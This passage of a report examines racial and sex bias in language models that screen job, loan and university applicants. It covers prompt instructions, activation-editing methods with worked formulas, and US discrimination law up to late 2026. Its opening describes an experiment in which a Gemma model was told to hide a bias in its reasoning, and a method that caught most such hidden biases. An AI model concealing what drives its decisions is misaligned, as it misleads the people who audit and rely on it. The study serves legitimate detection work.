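To test the method, the researchers told a Gemma model to favour or penalise certain details and either hide this in its reasoning or disclose it. The search found 85% of the hidden biases and excluded all the disclosed ones. It can miss influences that the first language model doesn't suggest. About a third of the biases it reported have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so the weaker ones need confirmation. An influence on the list isn't necessarily unfair. For example, a university may have good reasons to care about formal writing, even if a lender doesn't.

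A model's written reasoning can help find factual errors, such as a refusal based on a credit history that was never in the file, but it can't show that race or sex had no influence. Asking for reasoning reduced bias in some of Karvonen and Marks's tests, but Tan and colleagues found that asking for a short explanation could increase the differences between groups.

### Where instructions do help

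The successes mostly involve short, simple inputs. They include the results for Claude 2.0 and an experiment by Bowen and colleagues, in which a one-sentence instruction eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's racial gap in mortgage approvals. Results for other kinds of bias are mixed. Keita and colleagues cite one study in which fairness instructions reduced bias against disabled people, and another in which they hid bias without removing it.

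The newest models may have less need for an anti-bias instruction. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the models released since 2024 had small racial gaps without one. The audit's prompt named the firm and the location, so those details alone don't seem to cause gaps as large as the ones Karvonen and Marks measured. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gaps in five newer models, even when the models submitted their decisions through a software function, as they might in an automated hiring system.

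However, neither audit tested anti-bias prompts or added pages about company culture. *Minimal But Conditional* did add language about culture fit and found very small effects, which suggests that some newer models are less sensitive to such details than those of 2025. No published study seems to have repeated Karvonen and Marks's whole experiment on the models of late 2026.

An employer can test the instruction cheaply by submitting the same pairs of applications with and without it, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. The employer should compare the overall acceptance rate as well as the gap between groups, and check that the model still rates clearly stronger candidates higher.

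## Can bias be removed inside the model?

In hiring tests where instructions failed to remove bias, researchers cut the gaps between groups to at most 2.5 percentage points by editing the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. But this requires access to the model's internals, and the edits have side effects that an audit of matched pairs won't detect.

### How a trait can be a direction

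A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of several thousand numbers for every token. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, each list fixes a point in a space with several thousand dimensions.

Suppose a model processes many texts with Black names and many with White names, and the points for the two groups tend to lie in different places. The arrow from one group's average point to the other's is then a direction for race. A point's position along the arrow measures how strongly the text signals race to the model. Its position at right angles to the arrow can carry other information, such as the candidate's experience.

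### Moving every applicant to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks used this idea to edit four open models. They found the directions with the invented decision questions from Anthropic's 2023 study, not with the résumés on which they later tested the edit. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all tokens in the Black versions of the texts (*r*<sub>B</sub>) and in the White versions (*r*<sub>W</sub>). They divided the difference by the standard deviation of each number, σ, so that numbers that vary widely in all texts would not dominate. Then they shrank or stretched the result to a length of 1:

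$$d = \frac{r_B - r_W}{\sigma + 0.0001}, \qquad u = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

The tiny constant prevents division by zero. The midpoint between the two groups along the direction *u* is

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_B \cdot u + r_W \cdot u)$$

While the model reads an application, the edit moves each activation *v* to that midpoint and leaves its position at right angles to *u* alone:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

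Karvonen and Marks did this for race and sex together, at every token and every layer.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the Black versions average (6, 6), the White versions average (0, 2), and the standard deviations are 2 and 1. Ignoring the tiny constant, the scaled difference is (6/2, 4/1) = (3, 4), which has length 5, so *u* is (0.6, 0.8). The group averages lie at 8.4 and 1.6 along *u*, and their midpoint is 5.

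Now take one résumé whose Black-named version produces the activation (10, 5). Its position along *u* is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10, which is 5 past the midpoint, so the edit gives

$$v' = (10, 5) - 5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (7, 1)$$

If the White-named version produces (5.5, −1), its position is 2.5, and the edit moves it up by 2.5, also to (7, 1). The two versions are now identical at this layer. Real pairs also differ in other directions, so the edit would usually bring them closer together without making them identical.

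The scaling tilts *u* away from the straight line between the group averages, so the edit removes only part of the gap between them. In this example, the edited averages are still 2.4 apart, down from 7.2. Without scaling, they would be identical. Karvonen and Marks scaled the direction because this did less damage to the general abilities of the Gemma 3 models.

They chose the midpoint over zero for a similar reason. In the example, zero lies beyond both group averages, so it would be unusual for either group. Moving activations to zero worked for Gemma 2 and Mistral in early trials but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

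### Smaller gaps, different acceptance rates

When the prompt included details about Meta or General Motors, the edit reduced the gaps to under 2.5 percentage points in every case, and typically to under 1. It still worked when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. It also reduced the gaps between graduates of historically Black colleges and graduates of other colleges, even though the race direction came from texts that signalled race in other ways.

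The table shows two side effects. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and the acceptance rates are for prompts with realistic company details.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
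| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

MMLU scores fell by less than half a point for Mistral and Gemma 2, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the Gemma 3 models. With simple prompts, which had produced little bias, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes with realistic prompts mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma 3 12B. With Meta's details in the prompt, the model's racial gap averaged about 10 points, so it must have accepted roughly 59% of Black candidates and 48% of White ones. Raising the White rate to match would have brought the overall rate to 59%, but it rose to 67%, so the edit seems to have made the model more lenient in general. Mistral had accepted about 46% of Black candidates and 34% of White ones. After the edit it accepted about 33% overall, so Black candidates lost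 their advantage without any gain for White candidates.

An employer would therefore have to check the model's acceptance rate again after an edit. The employer should also check that the model still rates stronger candidates above weaker ones, which MMLU doesn't measure. The pairs of better and worse résumés that Castleman and colleagues built would be a suitable test.

### A subspace learned from decisions

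Nguyen and Tan located race by its effect on decisions, using a method called distributed alignment search. They took pairs of invented applicants with different names and qualifications, and looked for a subspace, a set of directions taken together, that carried the racial signal from the name. If *H*(*s*) and *H*(*t*) are the activations for the two applicants, the method replaces only the part of *H*(*t*) that lies inside the subspace:

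$$H(t)' = P_{\perp}H(t) + P\,H(s)$$

Here *P* keeps the part inside the subspace and *P*<sub>⊥</sub> keeps the rest. If the subspace captures race, the model should decide as if applicant *t* had applicant *s*'s name but *t*'s own qualifications. Training adjusts the subspace to make this happen as often as possible. For Gemma 2B, it happened in up to 85% of test cases in admissions and 84% in hiring. The best result for Llama 3.2 3B was 72%.

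To remove the bias, the researchers replaced the part inside the subspace with its average across applicants of all races. Gemma's bias score, which is zero when names never affect the decision, fell from 13.54 to 5.75 in admissions (57%) and from 8.55 to 5.31 in hiring (38%). Acceptance rates rose by 5 points in admissions and 2 points in hiring. Deleting that part entirely lowered the admissions score further, to 2.60, but made Gemma reject every job applicant. Averaging cut Llama's bias by 32% in admissions but failed in hiring.

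The subspace carried over poorly to other prompts. When the admissions details appeared as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, the averaging made Gemma reject about 96% of applicants. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the race subspace reduced bias from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging the whole activation did almost as well. The admissions subspace reduced bias in hiring from 7.28 to 2.67, but deleting 500 random directions also reduced it, to 3.95, so only part of the improvement depended on identifying race.

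Karvonen and Marks's directions carried over much better, for several possible reasons. Their models were several times larger, and they edited one direction per trait throughout the model, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions at a single token in one layer. A subspace that large, fitted to the decisions from one prompt, may also capture how that prompt leads to a yes or no. The two studies have no model in common, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

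### Race signals behind even-handed decisions

A model can treat two groups equally while its activations still distinguish them. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications with the same finances, one under a Black name and one under a White name. The model approved 27.13% of the Black-named applications and 27.27% of the White-named ones. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black one.

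Yet the average difference between the two versions' activations grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. To test whether this signal could affect decisions, the researchers amplified it:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\mu$$

where *h* is the activation, *μ* is the average difference between Black and White versions at that layer, and *α* is the strength of the push. They applied it to 32 White-named applications that the model had approved. At a strength of 40 in the middle layers, nearly all of the approvals became denials. Pushing Black-named applications towards the White average had little effect.

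Qwen2.5-14B also made even-handed decisions, but it showed the reverse pattern, with decisions on Black-named applications easier to flip. Llama 3.1 8B often stopped giving a valid answer when the researchers pushed it.

### Is a hidden signal dangerous?

The experiment shows that the signal can change decisions under extreme conditions. A strength of 40 means adding forty times the average difference in activations between Black and White names. That difference is about 1% of the size of a typical activation, so the added amount is about 40% of the activation's size, a larger change than any name on a real application would cause.

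The study's checks don't fully resolve this problem. Differences between two sets of names from the same race flipped far fewer decisions, but they were also much smaller, so multiplying them by the same strength gave a weaker push. Adding a late layer's signal to a middle layer at a strength of 10 was enough to flip all 32 approvals, and the researchers conclude that the late signal is meaningful rather than noise. But the late signal is longer, so a strength of 10 gives a bigger push than it would with the middle layer's own signal.

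In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) used a gentler intervention that kept the model's activations within the range seen for ordinary text. They removed the applicant's sex from 1,000 German credit profiles, then shifted the activations from the masculine to the feminine end of a gender direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, this changed the predicted probability of bad credit by 5 percentage points, with men rated as riskier. An ordinary audit, which changed the applicant's stated sex, found a difference of less than 1 point. Both methods found little bias in university admissions, so the internal test doesn't find bias everywhere. However, the researchers derived the gender direction from sentences about gender stereotypes, so it may include stereotyped traits as well as sex.

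The best reason to worry is that an ordinary change of prompt can also make an even-handed model biased. Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the mortgage study, had almost no racial gap in hiring until Karvonen and Marks added details about Meta to the prompt. The gap then favoured Black candidates, whereas amplifying the "Black" signal in the mortgage study led to denials. A hidden signal therefore means that a clean audit may not hold for a different prompt, but it doesn't show which group would lose out or that any group is losing out now.

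Tripathy and Buckmann leave open whether developers should erase information about race or sex from a model. The model may need it for legitimate tasks, and removing it could make the model less capable.

### Smaller internal differences can mean larger outward ones

An edit can make a model's activations more alike without making its answers more alike. *Fair on the Surface?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) tested models by asking them to recommend films, books and games to users described as men or women with the same tastes. In Qwen3-32B, removing the gender direction made the internal difference between the two versions almost eight times smaller. But the difference between the recommended films rose from 0.359 to 0.764, on a scale from 0 (identical lists) to 1 (nothing in common). The lists also became less alike in the other two cases measured. Some of this may be because the edit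 damaged the model generally, making its recommendations vary for reasons unrelated to gender. A list of ten films can also vary far more than a yes-or-no decision on a job applicant.

*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about speech recognition. Later layers can undo a change to an earlier one, so a successful shift in the activations confirms only that the intervention changed that layer, and an auditor still has to measure the decisions.

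Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, combine these steps into one procedure:

1. Make a second version of each person's record with a different race. Either change only the race entry, or have a language model also change any details that race might plausibly have affected.
2. Switch off each layer in turn to see which one contributes most to the effect of race on the prediction.
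3. Measure how much of that effect passes through the chosen layer.
4. Push the layer's activations away from the race direction, and check both the remaining effect and the accuracy of the predictions.

They tested it on a model that makes predictions from tables of data, not on a language model. One dataset was about urinary infections in young children and the other about reoffending. They tested four race directions on each dataset. The average effect of race on the predicted probability fell in seven of the eight cases, by 1.8 to 15.4 percentage points, and rose by 16.5 points in the other. The largest reduction lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, while several of the smaller ones caused no measurable loss.

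Directions learned from one dataset usually worked on the other, which is encouraging. But switching off the chosen layer removed only 1.6% of the effect of race, so the procedure did little to show where the model uses race. The framework is a reasonable plan for testing an edit, but there is no evidence yet that it works for job or loan applications.

### What an edit leaves in place

An employer can edit a model's activations only if it has access to them while the model runs. Karvonen and Marks could therefore test their remedy only on open models, although closed models had also shown large gaps. A customer who uses a closed model over the internet would need its developer to make the edit.

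Each trait also needs its own direction. Karvonen and Marks covered only Black and White candidates and only men and women, and an edit for those traits may not help with others. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations, with each candidate's traits stated outright. Post-trained models selected women 13% more often than men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In the final layer of one model, Olmo-3-32B, post-training shifted the effects of being female or Black towards hiring and the effect of disability away from it.

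Wang and colleagues also compared ten models before and after post-training, a direct test that most hiring audits lack. Post-training increased the advantages for women and Black candidates by about 400% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. But it also increased the weight the models gave to qualifications by 235% to 352%. Before post-training, the models had barely responded to qualifications, so much of the increase in the advantages and penalty may come from the models starting to take the profiles into account.

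Even a trait that has its own direction may survive the edit. Suppose that, along some other axis, the White versions lie at −1 and +1 and the Black versions at 0. Both groups average 0, so a method based on averages finds no difference, but a later layer could still tell them apart by their distance from 0. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, try to close this gap by training one small network to compress each activation and another to rebuild the original. The second network receives the trait separately, so the compressed version doesn't need to contain it. Training minimises

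$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rebuilding error}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dependence on the trait}}$$

where *λ* sets how much priority removing the trait gets over preserving everything else. Their guarantee of complete removal assumes that the trait is unrelated to the rest of the information. In real applications, race is correlated with colleges, languages and neighbourhoods. Removing every trace of it would then also remove information about the applicant that an employer or lender may legitimately want.

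If the edit leaves those details in, they can still act as proxies, as can a career break. Suppose an edit works perfectly, and the model accepts 40% of applicants without a career break and 10% of those with one, whatever their sex. If 10% of the men and 20% of the women have had a break, the acceptance rates are

$$0.9 \times 40\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 37\% \quad \text{for men}$$

$$0.8 \times 40\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 34\% \quad \text{for women}$$

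Matched pairs would show no gap, but the real applicant pool has a 3-point gap in favour of men. A stronger edit for sex wouldn't close it, because the model is responding to career breaks. The employer has to find out whether a break predicts worse job performance and, if it doesn't, stop the model from penalising it.

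## What does US discrimination law forbid?

Rejecting someone because of a Black name may be disparate treatment, while a penalty for career breaks is a neutral rule that may have a disparate impact. Federal law still forbids both kinds of discrimination in hiring, but since 2025 the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the ban on disparate impact.

Different laws cover hiring, lending and admissions. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in all kinds of lending on those grounds and also by age, marital status or income from public assistance. The Fair Housing Act also covers loans for buying or improving a home and loans secured by one. Title VI of the 1964 Act forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin at universities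 that take federal money.

### Is a model's reaction to a name intentional?

Title VII forbids an employer to reject someone "because of" race or sex. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel notes in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that this wording implies but-for causation, meaning that the employer would have decided differently if the applicant had been of another race or sex. A paired audit tests almost exactly that. Since 1991, an applicant can also win by showing that race was one motivating factor, though the employer owes no damages if it proves that it would have made the same decision anyway.

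An employer that rejects one woman because she is a woman has broken the law, even if it hires men and women at equal rates overall. This kind of discrimination is illegal without any minimum gap in hiring rates.

But an audit can show that names affected decisions without showing which applicants lost out because of race. In the invented audit of 1,000 applications, 40 advanced only under the White name and 20 only under the Black one. A model with the same tendency to change its answer for arbitrary reasons, but no racial preference, might have produced about 20 of each. So there is only about a 50% chance that a racial preference made the difference for a Black applicant among the 40, and a plaintiff normally has to show that this is more likely than not. Running the same application under many names from each group would give much better evidence.

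Courts usually describe disparate treatment as intentional discrimination, and no court seems to have decided whether a model's reaction to a name qualifies. Applicants can argue that the employer chose the model and acts on its answers, which change when a name suggests a different race. They can also cite a 1991 Supreme Court case about a battery maker that barred fertile women from jobs with lead exposure. The Court held that a policy that explicitly depends on sex is intentional discrimination even if the employer means no harm.

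The employer can argue that the battery maker knew its own policy, while a company that buys screening software may not know that it responds to names. This defense is much weaker if the company has seen an audit showing that it does and keeps using the model unchanged. Knowing that a neutral rule hurts one group doesn't by itself prove intent, but a model that changes its answer when only the name changes is hardly applying a neutral rule.

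Lenders may have a better defence. Under a 2026 rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal credit regulator, a neutral criterion that acts as a proxy is illegal only if the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or harm a protected group. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* reproduces the rule's wording. A lender could argue that a neighbourhood in the prompt is a neutral criterion and that the lender never meant to use it as a stand-in for race.

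These protections apply equally to White applicants and men. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of a majority group don't have to meet a higher standard of proof. This matters because recent models whose decisions change with the applicant's name mostly favour Black or female applicants.

### The three steps of disparate impact

The Supreme Court created the theory of disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it read Title VII as covering the consequences of employment practices, not just the motives behind them.

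In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), the Court made these cases harder to win. Workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery had shown that the cannery jobs went mostly to non-White people and the other jobs mostly to White people. The Court ruled that the workers had to identify the specific practice responsible. It also ruled that they had to prove the practice unjustified, instead of the employer having to prove it justified. Congress reversed the second ruling in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 but left the first in place. A case now has three steps:

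1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related" for the position and consistent with "business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The first step is hard with a language model because a single score reflects everything in the file. An applicant may be able to show that the scores disadvantage women without being able to show that career breaks are the reason. The 1991 Act could help here, because it lets a court treat the whole decision process as one practice if nobody can separate its parts for analysis. An employer might object that researchers can separate the parts by changing one detail at a time, as Arcuschin and colleagues did when they searched for unmentioned influences.

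At the second step, an employer needs evidence that the score is valid. The 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, issued by four federal agencies, recognise three kinds of evidence. An employer can show that scores statistically predict performance at work, that the test samples important parts of the job, or that it measures a trait that matters for doing the job well. Few employers could show any of these for a prompted language model, and evidence that its scores predict recruiters' choices would not be enough.

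### The four-fifths rule

The Guidelines also contain the best-known test for the first step. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most-selected group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact. So the impact ratio has to be at least 0.8. For selection rates of 20% and 30%, it is

$$\frac{20\%}{30\%} \approx 0.67$$

which fails. The rule depends on the ratio and not on the gap, so the same 2-point gap can pass or fail.

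| Lower selection rate | Higher selection rate | Gap, in percentage points | Impact ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 10 | 0.67 | Fails |
| 48% | 50% | 2 | 0.96 | Passes |
| 4% | 6% | 2 | 0.67 | Fails |

An employer can also go from passing the four-fifths rule to failing it just by raising its cut-off score. Suppose two groups' scores follow the same bell curve, except that one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. If half of the higher-scoring group meets the cut-off, about 42% of the other group does too, a ratio of 0.84. If the employer raises the cut-off so that only 10% of the higher-scoring group meets it, about 6.9% of the other group does, and the ratio falls to 0.69.

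The Guidelines treat the rule as a rough guide. If five of ten men and three of ten women advance, the ratio is 0.6, but the difference could easily be chance. Agencies can also act on a smaller difference if it is significant both statistically and in practice. With 10,000 applicants in each group, a gap as large as the one between 48% and 50% would arise by chance only about once in 200 times.

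A small effect of names on a model's decisions can therefore pass the four-fifths rule and still be disparate treatment. Suppose a model advances 50% of applications under White names and 48% of the same applications under Black names. Among 10,000 Black applicants with similar files, about 200 would lose an interview. An impact ratio above 0.8 would not defeat their disparate treatment claims. But if courts decide that the effect of a name on a model's decisions isn't intentional, those applicants would have to rely on disparate impact, and a ratio of 0.96 (48/50) would make their case difficult.

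### Less discriminatory alternatives

The third step matters more for language models than it did for pen-and-paper tests, because an employer can change the prompt, the cut-off or the model and rerun old applications at little cost. Suppose an employer uses model A and has tested two alternatives that cost the same.

| Invented example | Hires who perform well | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, in use | 80% | 0.70 |
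| Model B | 80% | 0.85 |
| Model C | 78% | 0.95 |

An applicant has a strong case if the employer refuses to switch to model B. The case is harder to make with model C, because the employer would have to accept slightly worse hires. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that an alternative must work just as well, taking cost into account, and that the applicant loses if the alternative's effectiveness is open to reasonable debate. Model C would not qualify as an alternative under that view.

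In practice, applicants will struggle to produce even a table like this one. They can't rerun the employer's system unless a court gives them access, and the first column requires job performance data, which are rare.

### When correcting for race is illegal

An employer that finds a disparity can't simply correct the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had given firefighters an exam for promotion to captain, which 64% of white candidates and 37.5% of Black candidates passed, an impact ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate impact lawsuit and threw out the results of this exam and a similar one for lieutenants. Firefighters who had done well sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in their favour because the city had acted on the race of the people who passed, which was disparate treatment.

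The Court held that an employer may do this only if it has a strong basis in evidence for believing it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Failing the four-fifths rule wasn't enough, because the city also needed strong evidence that the exams weren't job-related or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. The Court left open whether meeting this standard would also satisfy the Constitution.

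The Supreme Court said in Ricci v. DeStefano that an employer may consider, before using a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. An employer that compares three models before buying one is therefore in a much better legal position than one that sees too few women on its shortlist and reruns the applications until the list changes.

The 1991 Act also bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race or sex. If a model scores Black men slightly too low, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did in the audit by An and colleagues, adding the missing points to every Black man's score would only cancel the model's bias, but it would probably still break this ban. ECOA similarly bars lenders from using race or sex to correct a risk score.

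Stopping the model from responding to race, by removing names or by activation editing, is much safer than instructing it to favour diversity. That instruction may lead the model to prefer some applicants for their race, while the other two methods give no group a bonus. Courts don't seem to have considered activation editing, though.

The Office of Legal Counsel goes further than *Ricci*, arguing that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. That view is hard to reconcile with the third step of a disparate impact case, where an applicant can argue that an employer is liable because it refused an equally good model with less impact. On the Office's view, an employer that adopts the model because it has less impact might be discriminating against the group that loses places.

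Employers have also lost some official protection for voluntary affirmative action programmes. On July 6, 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) withdrew its 1979 guidelines on these programmes, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Supreme Court decisions from 1979 and 1987 that allow some of them still stand, but the Justice Department argues that later rulings have undermined those decisions.

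### What the admissions ruling means for essay-reading models

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard and the University of North Carolina for counting race in favour of some applicants, finding violations of Title VI and of the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The Court held that the universities' goals were too vague for judges to assess, that favouring some applicants harmed others because places were limited, and that the admissions programmes relied on stereotypes and had no end date.

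Universities may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, as long as they give credit for the individual's own qualities or abilities. An admissions officer can credit a student for courage in facing discrimination, but can't award points because the student is Black. A university that uses a model to score essays has to make sure the model follows this distinction, because Arcuschin and colleagues found that some models favoured minority applicants in university decisions. Even if the university stops asking about race, the model's scores could reintroduce an illegal preference.

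The preference for poorer applicants that Nghiem and colleagues measured is easier to defend legally, because income isn't a protected trait under Title VI. A university could still face a challenge if it adopted the preference as an indirect way to admit more Black or Hispanic students. In 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear such a challenge to a selective high school in Virginia, leaving in place a lower court's ruling for the school. The Office of Legal Counsel cites the dissent from that decision in support of its stricter view.

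### The federal retreat

President Trump began the retreat from disparate impact enforcement on April 23, 2025, with the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). He told agencies to make such enforcement a low priority, review their pending cases and existing court settlements, and list the regulations they could repeal. He also told the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state laws on disparate impact. A president can't repeal a statute, so the order left Title VII unchanged.

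In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations. The CFPB issued a rule on lending on April 22, 2026, which took effect on July 21. For almost 50 years, its lending regulation had stated that Congress intended lenders to face the same "effects test" that employers faced under *Griggs*. The regulation now states that ECOA contains no such test.

The CFPB argues mainly from ECOA's wording, which seems to favour its position. The law forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a protected trait and doesn't mention effects. When the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it relied partly on wording about consequences that ECOA's central ban lacks. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* relies more on history, which seems to favour the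 CFPB's critics. Committee reports from the 1970s show that Congress had *Griggs* in mind, and Congress later amended ECOA several times without rejecting the effects test.

Courts will have to choose, because in 2024 they stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. The National Fair Housing Alliance has already asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the rule. The group also objects to the procedure, including the comment period, which lasted only 32 days but drew more than 60,000 comments. The group didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case.

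In employment, the EEOC stopped pursuing disparate impact claims and formalized this in an enforcement plan on June 4, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026). Five days later, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in an opinion that the 1978 Guidelines are unconstitutional and that an employer need only show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. The opinion binds federal agencies but not courts, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026).

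The EEOC plans to withdraw its version of the Guidelines in two parts. It intends to repeal the test-validation standards without public comment, and in July it projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. It must take comments before repealing the duty to keep records that allow employers to compare selection rates by race and sex. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the White House was reviewing the planned withdrawal in October, and no final rule seems to have been issued by early December.

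The EEOC has also moved against related rules. In July, it voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). In October, it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants for criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

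### The case for and against disparate impact

The Office of Legal Counsel's best argument is that disparate-impact theory pushes employers towards the discrimination that Title VII forbids. Nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others. If each disparity can lead to an expensive lawsuit, an employer's cheapest protection is to make its selection rates match across groups, which means choosing people by race. New Haven did something close to this when it threw out its exams. The Guidelines add to the pressure by making it burdensome to prove that a requirement is valid. They list 34 pieces of documentation as essential for a statistical study of job performance.

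The invented loan example with calibrated scores partly supports this argument. The lender judged everyone's risk correctly, yet its approval rates of 50% and 80% give an impact ratio of about 0.63, so a disparity that large does not prove unfairness. But the lender could defend itself at the second step by showing that its score predicts default. Much of the dispute is about how much evidence a company should have to produce at that step.

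The Office reads the law as forbidding very little. It wants courts to presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks are job-related, and to find liability only when a practice has no plausible connection to the job. Nearly any model that compares résumés with a job description would meet that standard, even if nobody had tested its validity. This reading is hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act, which requires the employer to prove that a practice is job-related.

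The Office also wants to treat disparate impact as a way to uncover hidden intent, not as a separate kind of discrimination. *Griggs* is an obstacle because the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power despite a finding that the company had no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that the finding was doubtful, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced the test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about the company, but the Court expressly said that good intentions would not make such a practice lawful.

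Searching for hidden intent misses the main problem with language models, which is that a model can pick up a proxy from its training text without anyone at the developer or the employer wanting it to. If the law covers only disparities that suggest a bad motive, it will miss many that models produce. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only EEOC commissioner appointed by a Democratic president, objected to the June enforcement plan partly because AI hiring tools can contain biases.

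Supporters of the retreat see AI as a reason for it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) argues that the old lending rule discouraged lenders from using better models because they couldn't predict which statistical differences would cause them legal trouble. A more accurate model might approve creditworthy people whom an older score rejects. But there is little evidence that language models judge credit risk better than conventional scores, so this argument is stronger for statistical models with a record of predicting repayment.

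### What applicants can still use

The federal changes have affected lending and admissions more than the law on hiring.

| Decision | Main federal law | Disparate impact claims, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Title VII | Applicants can sue, but the EEOC no longer pursues these claims |
| Home loans | Fair Housing Act | Borrowers can sue, though the housing department proposed in January to repeal its regulation |
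| Credit cards, car loans and personal loans | ECOA | The CFPB says the law doesn't allow them, but a court could disagree |
| University admissions | Title VI | Applicants have been unable to sue since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling |

A separate law covers age discrimination in hiring, and the Office of Legal Counsel explicitly excluded it from its opinion. The opinion therefore does not cover the age claims in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in which older applicants challenge screening software.

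State law covers some of what federal law doesn't. New Jersey has adopted detailed rules that allow disparate impact claims in employment, housing and lending. New York's financial regulator wrote to lenders the day the CFPB published its rule to remind them that decisions with a disparate impact may still be illegal in the state. A lender that operates nationally therefore can't ignore disparate impact, even for credit cards.

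Companies' legal risk may outlast today's federal policy. Borrowers generally have five years to sue under ECOA, so a court could examine a 2026 model in 2031, under a different administration. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), economists and lawyers advise employers to keep monitoring their hiring data for similar reasons. Yet some of those economists have seen fewer new clients ask for broad audits in recent years.

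Without the EEOC, applicants have to find the evidence themselves. A rejected applicant doesn't know how the model scored anyone else, and may not know the employer used one. If the EEOC also repeals the duty to keep selection records by race and sex, some employers may no longer have the figures needed to calculate an impact ratio.

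## Who is liable, and what must employers and lenders disclose?

Employers remain liable for discrimination when software does the screening, and a federal judge has ruled that the software's vendor may be liable too. She hasn't yet decided whether the software in that case discriminated. Lenders must give applicants specific reasons for refusing them, but employers generally don't have to explain rejections, so many job applicants never learn whether a program scored them.

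### Suing the vendor instead of the employer

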